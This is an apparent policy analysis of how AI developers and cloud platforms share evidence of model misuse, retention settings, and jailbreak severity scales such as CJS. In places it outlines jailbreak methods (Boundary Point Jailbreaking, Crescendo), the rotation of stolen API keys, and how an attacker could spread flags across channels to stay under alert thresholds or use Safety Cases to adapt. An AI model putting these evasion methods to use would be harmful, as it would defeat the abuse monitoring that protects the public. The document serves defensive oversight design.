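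The stage of the attack was more informative. Most accounts used Claude to prepare, and 560 of them used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. This modest gap may partly result from the scoring method, which gives activities such as lateral movement the highest risk weight. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score before correlating that score with skill, but they describe no similar correction here. An alarm triggered only by lateral movement would also have missed the other 778 accounts.

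Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56%. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so a company that only counted techniques would have missed the rise. Guru and colleagues interpret it as a sign that attackers are moving towards riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

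The way Guru and colleagues selected the accounts limits how far their results generalize. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to map, so it leaves out attackers who left little trace. It also has no harmless users for comparison, so we can't tell from it how often honest penetration testers do the same things. The risk scores draw on activity in Anthropic's own app, coding tool and API. Guru and colleagues don't mention traffic from the cloud platforms, so we also can't tell from the study how often attackers spread their work over several channels.

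### Stolen keys and shared infrastructure

Conventional security methods work best when the abuser has crossed a boundary, usually by stealing an API key, the string of characters that a customer's software sends to identify its account. Anthropic described several such thefts in September 2026. People it suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters took AI keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist built a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them, so that his requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests.

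A stolen key gives the thief free computing power and something to sell. It also hides the thief's identity, since the company's records point to an innocent customer. The proper response is then much like ordinary incident handling, which means telling the owner and replacing the key. Banning the account would punish one of the victims. Unlike the attacker's eventual targets, the owner is someone the platform knows how to reach and who can say which requests were genuine.

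Stolen keys are a problem on cloud platforms too. In *Artificial authentication*, an analysis for the security company Red Canary, Graeber examined the abuse of models on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Attackers there prefer keys to other credentials because a key works until someone regenerates it. In real incidents, Red Canary had seen attackers use an old version of the service's interface to list the models a victim had set up and so learn what they could exploit.

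Azure's logs made these thefts difficult to investigate. When a customer signs in through Microsoft's identity system, the log records who made each request, but a request made with a key has no identity attached. In the October 2024 examples that Graeber analysed, the standard log recorded the length of a prompt but not its text. Customers who wanted the text had to put a separate gateway in front of the model and configure it to save up to 8,192 bytes of each request. Without that gateway, a company that discovered someone had used its key would have no record of its own showing what they had asked for.

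Payment details, email addresses and network connections can link accounts whose prompts have nothing obvious in common. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news websites to one French advertising agency partly because they used the same hosting. When a model runs on Bedrock, AWS holds the billing records that help link accounts, so Anthropic may understand the attack technique better while AWS has better evidence of who is using it.

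These traces can also mislead, because an address or a card that connects two accounts may lead to a reseller with many clients rather than a single attacker. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic moved to another pool of accounts, and some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

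### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions with a model are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 99 sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 1% of its flags are real.

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion alerts, but an analyst can often resolve those with little effort, for example by asking an employee whether she logged in from Lisbon last night. Asking a customer whether he is really a penetration tester is much less useful.

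A second, independent signal improves the odds enormously. Suppose that investigators can check whether an account shares a payment card with one they have already banned, and that such a match is 100 times likelier for a malicious session than for a harmless one. The odds that a session with both signals is malicious are the original odds multiplied by the strength of each signal:

$$\frac{100}{9{,}999{,}900} \times \frac{0.99}{0.001} \times 100 \approx 0.99$$

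Odds of 0.99 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 50%. If the match appears in 90% of malicious sessions and 0.9% of harmless ones, investigators are left with 89 real cases and 90 false ones, few enough for a small team to review.

The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent among malicious sessions and also among harmless ones. In particular, harmless sessions that the classifier wrongly flags must be no more likely than other harmless sessions to show a payment match. Many pairs of signals don't meet this condition because the same innocent activity triggers both.

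The second signal could instead be the presence of hacking tools, which might also appear in 90% of malicious sessions and 0.9% of harmless ones. But penetration testers use such tools all the time, and these testers probably account for many of the classifier's mistakes. If the tools appear in 45% of the wrongly flagged sessions, investigators still have the 89 real cases, but also about 4,500 false ones. A flagged session that also contains hacking tools then has only a 2% chance of being malicious, up from 1% for flagged sessions overall.

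Counting flags by account has the same problem. If false flags were random, a harmless customer with 20 sessions would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of collecting three. But false flags are not random, and a penetration tester doing legitimate work might collect three in one morning.

Agreement between companies can be equally misleading. If a developer and a platform use similar classifiers, a harmless customer who sets off one is likely to set off the other, and two companies that have read the same outside report have only one piece of evidence between them. An attacker who splits his work into innocent-looking pieces may also get past both classifiers, so the absence of flags from both is less reassuring than it appears. A victim's network logs or a customer's report of a stolen key would be a better second signal, because neither depends on anyone's interpretation of the prompts.

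## Arranging who can see misuse

A developer and its platforms can agree on a threat level only if they see the same evidence. Often they don't, because each company may hold records only for its own channel.

In a hypothetical case, an actor who wants a model's help with a cyberattack opens three accounts, one with the developer and one on each of two cloud platforms. Each company stores and reviews the traffic on its own channel. Over 30 days, a classifier flags 12 of the actor's requests, four on each channel. Each company alerts its investigators when an account collects five flags in 30 days, so none of the investigators are alerted, and all three companies would honestly report that the situation was routine.

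The actor has in fact used the whole of his allowance. With $k$ channels that each alert at $t$ flags, the largest number of flags he can collect without an alert is

$$k(t-1) = 3 \times (5-1) = 12$$

If every company lowered its threshold to four, they would catch him, but a more careful actor could still collect nine flags while staying below the threshold at each company, and investigators would have to check many more harmless customers. Pooling the evidence works better, provided the companies can agree on who can see which evidence.

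### Who could do the reviewing

The developer could review prompts and outputs from every channel. It would then see all 12 requests, and it probably knows better than anyone what a new jailbreak of its model looks like. It might still not realise that one person made all 12, since a platform such as AWS holds the names and payment details. This option also exposes customers the most. A hospital that bought the model from a cloud company would have a second company reading its prompts, and the cloud company would be giving its customers' work to a supplier that also sells to those customers directly.

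If each platform reviews its own channel, the data stays with a company that already hosts much of what the customer does. The platform's reviewers know who the customer is and may notice the customer also misusing another developer's model. But platform A would see only four of the 12 requests, and its staff might not recognise a technique that the developer had already seen elsewhere.

Customers could review their own traffic. A bank can quickly find out whether its security team ordered a penetration test, which outsiders struggle to do. Nobody outside the bank has to read anything confidential. However, the bank sees only its own accounts, and attackers who open their own accounts won't report the misuse.

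The companies could also leave the content where it is and exchange only flags and counts. This could reveal the total of 12 without any company sharing a prompt. But flags and counts can't distinguish a criminal from a penetration tester, and they won't reveal an operation like GTG-1002's if no classifier flags the separate pieces. Sharing them also affects privacy, since a customer wrongly flagged by one company would now be under suspicion at three.

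### Bedrock's retention modes

Bedrock already has a graduated setting for who may see content, although the steps measure how much the customer permits and have nothing to do with the current threat. AWS puts the four modes in order from least to most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

Under `none`, AWS doesn't store or share prompts and outputs. Under `default`, the model's own policy applies, so AWS may keep data to prevent abuse, but the developer doesn't receive it. Under `aws_review`, AWS may keep the content and have people review it. Under `provider_data_share`, which AWS now calls a legacy setting, AWS may pass content to the developer.

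A customer can choose a mode for one project or for its whole account in an AWS Region. The project's setting overrides the account's, and if the customer has set neither, the model's own default applies. Each model also has a minimum mode, and if the customer's mode is below it, Bedrock lists the model as unavailable or rejects the request with an error. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have a minimum of `aws_review`, so customers on `none` or `default` can't use them.

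Choosing a higher mode doesn't by itself produce more evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 works under `none`, so AWS stores nothing from it, even for a customer who has chosen `aws_review` to use Fable. Investigators who suspected that customer of misusing Opus 4.8 would have no prompts to read. To collect later prompts, Anthropic and AWS would have to raise the model's minimum mode, which would cut off every customer whose mode was too low, and they still couldn't recover earlier requests. Companies that want this evidence in an emergency therefore have to start collecting it while the threat level is still routine.

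Some customers have reasons to refuse human review. AWS publishes a sample policy for organisations that accept storage by AWS but not human review. Even a trustworthy organisation loses access to Fable if it adopts this policy.

### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

In June 2026, Fable 5 accepted only one mode, `provider_data_share`. InfoQ reported that Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic stated on its support page that the data would stay in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both could be true if the data was kept in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. He also noted that neither company had explained this clearly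 in writing.

The suspension of Fable 5 interrupted this rule three days after it took effect. By October, AWS had moved to the present arrangement, in which it does the reviewing itself. Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June can keep that setting, because it still meets Fable's minimum even though AWS shares nothing under it.

AWS gives two slightly different accounts of what it may review. In its guide to the retention modes, it reserves the right to review any Fable request, but in its description of abuse detection, it limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A customer deciding whether to accept review would want to know which is right.

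The change meant that one fewer company could read a Bedrock customer's prompts, but it also made joint detection harder. AWS can now look for patterns of misuse within Bedrock, and Anthropic can look within its own service, but neither can compare the two sets of prompts.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Azure

Under the terms for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to store nothing. This exposes far fewer customers than keeping all Fable traffic does. But when an account reaches its fifth flag, investigators have only the flagged requests, not the ordinary-looking ones around them, which could make up most of the attack in a campaign like GTG-1002's.

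Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure and doesn't give OpenAI access to the content. Its systems look for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models usually review the sample first. Authorised Microsoft employees can then read content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there.

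Approved customers can opt out of the storage and the human review. Microsoft may still check their requests automatically as they arrive. If it sees signs of severe or recurring abuse, it may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. This resembles a threat level for a single customer, since stronger signs of abuse lead Microsoft to ask for more visibility. Microsoft doesn't describe telling OpenAI or another platform about the abuse.

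### What regulated firms objected to

Many companies had chosen Bedrock because developers couldn't see their data. The service had passed their legal and security reviews because of that guarantee, but in June they found that it didn't cover Fable. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the new terms a deal breaker. A user with health data pointed out that his organisation had the legally required privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic. Farris worried that US authorities could compel Anthropic to hand over European customers' data. He also complained that AWS had introduced the setting with the models, which gave security teams no time to block it.

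Microsoft seems to have had similar concerns, even though it sells Claude through Foundry. It reportedly limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the 30-day rule (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, 2026).

Anthropic's regulated customers told it that giving another company access to their data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Many accepted that a person should check what the automated systems flagged, but they wanted that person to be their own employee, because rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports.

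These objections raise the question of how much storage is needed to detect misuse, though they don't refute the case for storing data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

Anthropic had acknowledged in a report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI instead promised eligible customers on 19 August that they could keep zero data retention on its frontier models, and Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September. Competition for these customers seems to have shaped the outcome at least as much as any new finding about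 detection.

### Storage under the customer's keys

Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the 30-day record but moves it into the customer's cloud storage. The record can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The customer holds the encryption keys and sets the access rules. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time. Anthropic wants the scans to catch stolen credentials, AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

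When the software flags transcripts, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

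The customer may also see less than this suggests. According to Exame, EFS stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. A Safety Case doesn't include the prompts either. A customer that keeps no logs of its own might therefore have a transcript identifier and a category of harm but no easy way to see what its employee asked for. Customers would be wise to test what they can see before they rely on the system.

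EFS entered public beta on 23 November 2026, for eligible customers only. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists it as available on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and in Google's managed version, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. A joint threat level would depend on who receives the alert on those two channels, and it isn't clear whether that is the cloud company, Anthropic or both.

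There is also a temporary gap on Bedrock, where customers eligible for EFS can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. Until these customers move to EFS, their prompts aren't stored, so no one can look back through them for a pattern of misuse.

OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing (PSP), in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems compare related requests, and the content is stored either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the content.

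OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By late November, it listed PSP in its terms for approved API customers and referred them to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

In August the two developers still disagreed about how much content they needed. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS, in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI was satisfied with keeping the alert and leaving the case to the customer. EFS brings Anthropic close to OpenAI's position. Gogia also observed that these systems leave the customer to do the forensic work that is still needed.

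| Arrangement | What someone stores | Who can review it | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock, standard terms | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | No content |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No content |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Content selected for review | Microsoft | No content |
| Claude with EFS | 30 days of traffic, in the customer's storage | Automated systems, then the customer | An alert without content |
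| OpenAI's own service with PSP | Traffic under the customer's control or keys | Automated systems, then the customer | Category and severity |

EFS and PSP each give one customer a better view of its own traffic on one service, so neither solves the problem of the actor with three accounts. In its September announcement, Anthropic didn't explain whether EFS can connect records that two customers hold under different keys.

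### When the customer is the abuser or ignores the flag

Sending the flag to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, since the customer wants the theft to stop. It also works against a rogue employee, unless that employee is the one who reads the alerts.

If the customer is the attacker, a Safety Case shows them which transcripts the software flagged and for what kind of harm, so they can adjust their method. They can also report that the requests were harmless, and Anthropic can't read the requests to check. Because they hold the keys and set the access rules, they might be able to lock the scanner out, although Anthropic could presumably stop serving them in response.

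Eligibility checks reduce this risk. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for an extortion group, and a typical attacker would probably find it easier to steal a bank's key than to pass as a bank. But an attacker who gets through the checks can then misuse the model with less risk of being noticed.

Anthropic can act on its own alert, but without seeing the content it must either cut off a customer that may well be innocent or trust one that may be lying. Most alerts are likely to be false, so suspending a hospital over a single alert would usually be a mistake.

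OpenAI addresses this dilemma with a provision called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for particular models. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Of all these terms, this provision deals most directly with an abusive customer, but OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before the change, which gives an attacker time to leave, and it can read only what the customer sends after the change.

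Customers that ignore their flags are probably a more common problem than customers that are attackers. As Help Net Security wrote in September, the customer's security team is now responsible for the alert queue and must find the staff for it. A team that has closed 50 false alarms may not look closely at the next alert. Anthropic's September announcement set no deadline for a response. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend customers who don't answer its questions about suspected violations, but it hasn't said that this covers an unanswered Safety Case.

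An agreement between the companies could fill this gap with two rules. If the customer didn't answer a serious flag within a fixed period, it would lose the right to private review until it answered. If the customer answered that the activity was harmless, the developer would record the answer but keep counting the flag. Otherwise an abusive customer could clear its own record each time, and nobody would notice it doing so on several channels.

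### Revealing the twelve requests

In the invented case, the three companies have to exchange flag counts for individual accounts, including counts too low for an alert, and they need a way to recognise that the three accounts belong together. They had no alerts to share, and sharing each channel's total number of flags wouldn't help, since four extra flags would go unnoticed among thousands.

Suppose the actor paid for all three with the same card. The companies could convert card numbers into codes with a *keyed hash*, a calculation that gives everyone who holds the secret key the same code for the same card. They would then need to exchange only the code, the type of harm, the number of flags and the period in which they occurred.

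| Channel | Card code | Type of harm | Period | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 7F3A | Cyber | Days 1–30 | 4 |
| Platform A | 7F3A | Cyber | Days 1–30 | 4 |
| Platform B | 7F3A | Cyber | Days 1–30 | 4 |
| Total | 7F3A | Cyber | Days 1–30 | 12 |

These records contain no prompts, names or card numbers. The companies have to use the same period, because counts for a calendar month and for the last 30 days may cover different requests. They also need similar classifiers, or at least a rough idea of how theirs compare, since a flag from a very sensitive classifier is weaker evidence of misuse.

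Each company could report only accounts with four or more flags, since anyone with 12 flags across three channels must have at least four on one of them. The others would look up the code and reply with their own counts, however low. More generally, to find everyone with at least $T$ flags across $k$ channels, each company reports accounts with at least $T/k$ flags, rounded up. Customers with only one or two flags stay out of the exchange unless another company reports the same card.

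Even this short record would be awkward to produce in some channels. In Foundry, for example, Anthropic has the flags and Microsoft has the billing details, so the two companies would have to cooperate to fill in a single row. They would also have to check whether their contracts allow it, because it's unclear whether a promise not to share a customer's content covers a count of flags.

The codes protect customers only partly. Card numbers are short enough that a company with the key could calculate the code for every possible number and use the results to find the number behind any code. The companies might therefore send their records to a neutral body that does the matching but doesn't hold the key.

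An actor who used three different cards would defeat this method, and the companies would have to look for another link, such as a shared internet address. A match can also be innocent, for instance if the card belongs to a security firm that buys from several clouds, so someone still has to read the requests. The developer can read the four requests sent to its own service, but it has to ask the reviewers at platforms A and B about the other eight.

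## Defining the levels

A developer and its platforms may disagree about how to respond to a threat even when they see the same evidence. At one company, "high" might mean that an engineer should look at the problem on Monday, while at another it might mean that staff should start cutting off customers tonight. The companies therefore have to define each level before they need it.

### What a level has to contain

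A level that several companies can act on needs:

- a definition of the situation it describes
- the evidence that the companies must have before they declare it
- the people who may declare it
- the duties of each company while it lasts
- a date on which it expires or the companies must review it

The June order against Fable 5 lacked at least two of these, since Anthropic wasn't sure what evidence it was based on and the conditions for lifting it emerged only later.

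The duties have to name companies, because the same instruction can fall to different companies on different channels. On Bedrock, AWS would carry out an instruction to suspend an account. On Foundry, either Anthropic or Microsoft could probably do it, and each might assume that the other had.

Companies have published much more about rating individual jailbreaks than about declaring threat levels, but these ratings can help in choosing a level. A developer and a platform can more easily agree on a response when they know a jailbreak's rating and know that someone is using it than when one of them calls a situation serious.

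### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates individual jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted it to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing the risk, which they had lacked in June. The scale has five bands. A CJS-0 jailbreak is only of informational interest, while CJS-1 to CJS-4 stand for low, medium, high and critical severity. Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it.

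Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what it gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real problem.

| Axis | Question for the reviewers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
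| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

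Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain is about skill at hacking, so reviewers ask whether the output would help an expert or only a novice. Ease of weaponization is about skill at using AI models. A jailbreak might take a gifted prompter a week to reproduce but yield an exploit that experienced hackers couldn't have written. That jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

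Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to identify the real ones, and the model was supposed to supply that expertise.

Reviewers begin with capability gain. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a provisional band. They may raise the band if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, or if it could combine with other known jailbreaks into something worse.

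The ban on lowering a band makes sense because developers will apply the scale to their own models. It prevents a developer that wants to keep selling a model from arguing for a lower band after a bad total. The developer could still score the axes leniently, so the rule is much more useful if someone else can check the scores.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, which mark the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

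### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic also uses a real vulnerability to show how a rating depends on when it is made. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives attackers a new capability and reviewers rate it as more severe. In the present-day version, every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, although the model has done essentially the same thing.

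The stop at zero matters a lot in the present-day version. A jailbreak that is all over the internet and works on the first try would score high for discoverability and ease of weaponization, but reviewers never reach those axes. This seems right, because a jailbreak that only reveals what everyone already knows isn't dangerous, however easy it is to use.

The December 2021 version shows why reviewers need some discretion. If the technique finds only one vulnerability, Log4Shell, its breadth is 0. If it is also hard to use and only a trusted researcher knows about it, nearly all of its points come from capability gain. The total could be modest for a flaw that would let an attacker into servers worldwide. Reviewers could raise the band, since a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's examples.

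A rating can go out of date. Reviewers can't use their judgement to lower a band, but rescoring the same jailbreak a year later, against better public tools, could produce a lower total. Companies that share ratings should date them and agree on when to rescore the jailbreaks.

Discoverability can change too, usually for the worse. CNAS describes how quickly the balance between attackers and defenders shifted in early 2026. In January, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which works on models whose internals the attacker can't see. The attacker randomly distorts a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, then improves the attack text to raise the share that gets through while gradually removing the distortions,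 until the undistorted prompts get through too. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

These results involve different models and defences, so they don't measure how much easier jailbreaking became. But if a technique scored 0 for discoverability because specialists took months to find it, that score may soon be too low.

The scale also favors Anthropic's position in the dispute over Fable 5. Capability gain is close to the measure Anthropic used in June, which was what the jailbreak had actually produced. On Anthropic's results, other models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so the capability gain would be close to zero and reviewers might well have stopped at CJS-0. An official might still have worried about what else the same technique could get out of Fable 5. The breadth axis partly covers this, but reviewers don't score it if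 they stop at CJS-0. They could avoid stopping too soon by scoring capability gain on the best output they can get with the technique, instead of on the example in the original report.

### Different dangers with the same total

Adding up the scores makes the scale easy to use, but very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Anthropic gives 4 as the highest score for capability gain. If the other axes also run from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scores 4-4-0-0, in the order of the table above, and one that scores 2-2-2-2 both total 8.

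The 4-4-0-0 jailbreak gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but it is very hard to find and use. A well-funded state group might be the only attacker that has it. The companies would want to keep the technique secret, fix the weakness quietly and search their records for anyone who had already used it. The 2-2-2-2 jailbreak is moderately useful and moderately easy to get hold of. The companies should expect a larger number of less capable users, and might tighten a classifier at once, even if this annoyed some customers.

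There is a reasonable defence of adding the scores. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If each point on an axis multiplies the danger by some number $b$, then adding points amounts to multiplying dangers:

$$b^4 \times b^4 \times b^0 \times b^0 = b^2 \times b^2 \times b^2 \times b^2 = b^8$$

On this reading, the two jailbreaks are about equally dangerous overall, just as one large flood and many small ones can do the same damage. They may still require different preparations, as the floods would. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same on every axis, which would be hard to show.

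The problem extends beyond a single pair. With four axes scored from 0 to 4, 70 different sets of scores add up to 8, even excluding those with no capability gain. One of them is 1-0-4-3, which describes a trick that almost anyone can find and use but that gives an attacker hardly anything.

The easiest remedy is for companies to send one another all four scores along with the band. This keeps most of the considerable gain in consistency. In June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and Sacks called it serious, but neither side could tell from the other's description what to test. If each had scored the jailbreak on all four axes, they would probably have found that they disagreed mainly about capability gain and could have run the tests on other models in the first few days.

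### The Forum's framework and other alternatives

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it is meant to give members a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, and the capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

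The floor and ceiling should help with the problem of equal totals. A ceiling would stop the 1-0-4-3 trick from ranking alongside a jailbreak that gives experts new abilities, however popular the trick became. A floor would stop a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating just because few people knew about it. The CJS draft leaves powerful but obscure jailbreaks to discretion, and its only limit on popular but weak ones is the stop at zero.

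It isn't clear whether the Forum's framework will replace the CJS scale. Until that is settled, companies should name the scale and its version whenever they share a rating, because a capability gain of 3 is the highest score in the Forum's framework but the second highest on the CJS scale.

In June, before Anthropic published the CJS draft, CNAS proposed four axes in a proposal for the US government that suggested categories without numerical scores. Three overlap with Anthropic's. "Unlocks" covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere, much like capability gain. "Universality" resembles breadth but extends beyond cybersecurity, so a prompt that worked for both hacking and biological weapons would rank above one that worked only for hacking. "Diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, which combines discoverability with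 part of ease of weaponization.

CNAS's fourth axis, "depth", has no direct counterpart on the CJS scale. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a long conversation or hours of autonomous work. Kumari describes a conversational jailbreak called Crescendo, in which an attacker leads a model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless questions. Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Depth would have been useful for describing the GTG-1002 campaign, whose operators needed Claude to keep cooperating through a whole attack.

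Another scheme comes from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and ranks the techniques by score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10, based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. The number of vendors would also be useful in a joint scheme, because Bedrock and Google Cloud both sell models from several developers. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and GPT and only Claude is restricted, the attacker can still use another model on the same platform.

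### Criticism from software security

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, considers Anthropic's four axes a solid foundation. But it warns that organisations misused CVSS, a severity score for software vulnerabilities, by treating a high score as an order to act. A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The article cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for years, until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced the scores with a decision method that considers more of the context.

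The CJS scale has the same limitation. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get a technique, and a technique that is easy to get may still have no users. Evidence of use has to come from the misuse signals the companies collect. A joint scheme should therefore never turn a CJS band directly into a threat level.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the axes leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This matters when companies set one level for all channels, because customers may use the model differently on each. A platform whose customers run many autonomous agents could reasonably want a higher level than the developer would choose based on its own traffic. The platform usually knows more about those customers, so the agreement should give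 it a way to argue for a higher level.

The newsletter's other concern is that outsiders may not trust the ratings if the companies that sell the models also maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber would prefer an established security body to run it, and considers OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, the most natural choice. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he or she isn't a neutral judge. Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the project's founding members, so moving the scale there would involve other organizations without removing the companies that sell the models.

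Resilient Cyber feared that every laboratory and regulator would end up with its own scale. At least five overlapping schemes already exist, from Anthropic and its partners, the Frontier Model Forum, CNAS, OWASP and 0DIN.

### Lessons from public warning systems

Governments have used threat levels for much longer than AI companies have, and one well-known scheme, the US Homeland Security Advisory System, failed. Introduced in 2002, it rated the risk of terrorism as green, blue, yellow, orange or red. The national level never fell below yellow. An official who lowered it would have taken the blame for any attack that followed, while leaving it unchanged carried little risk for anyone. A change from yellow to orange also came with no clear instructions for most people, so they learned to ignore it.

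The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the US colour-coded threat levels in 2011. Each alert under the new system describes a particular threat, suggests what people should do about it and carries an expiry date. Officials can extend an alert, but they now have to justify keeping it in place rather than lifting it. AI companies will need a similar rule, because an employee who proposes lowering a threat level will fear blame just as those officials did.

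The replacement had a different weakness. Its two alerts, "elevated" and "imminent," both required a credible threat, and the government issued neither for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a less urgent "bulletin" for general trends and developments, which it has used regularly since. A joint scale for AI models needs a similar low level. If companies can only do nothing or restrict paying customers, they will wait too long to act and be reluctant to share weak evidence with one another.

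The United States also has a severity scale for cyber incidents, adopted in 2016, which runs from level 0 (baseline) to level 5 (emergency). An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and federal agencies can then form a group to coordinate their response. The scale therefore affects how agencies work together, as a threat level should, but it rates incidents one at a time, so it is closer to a severity rating.

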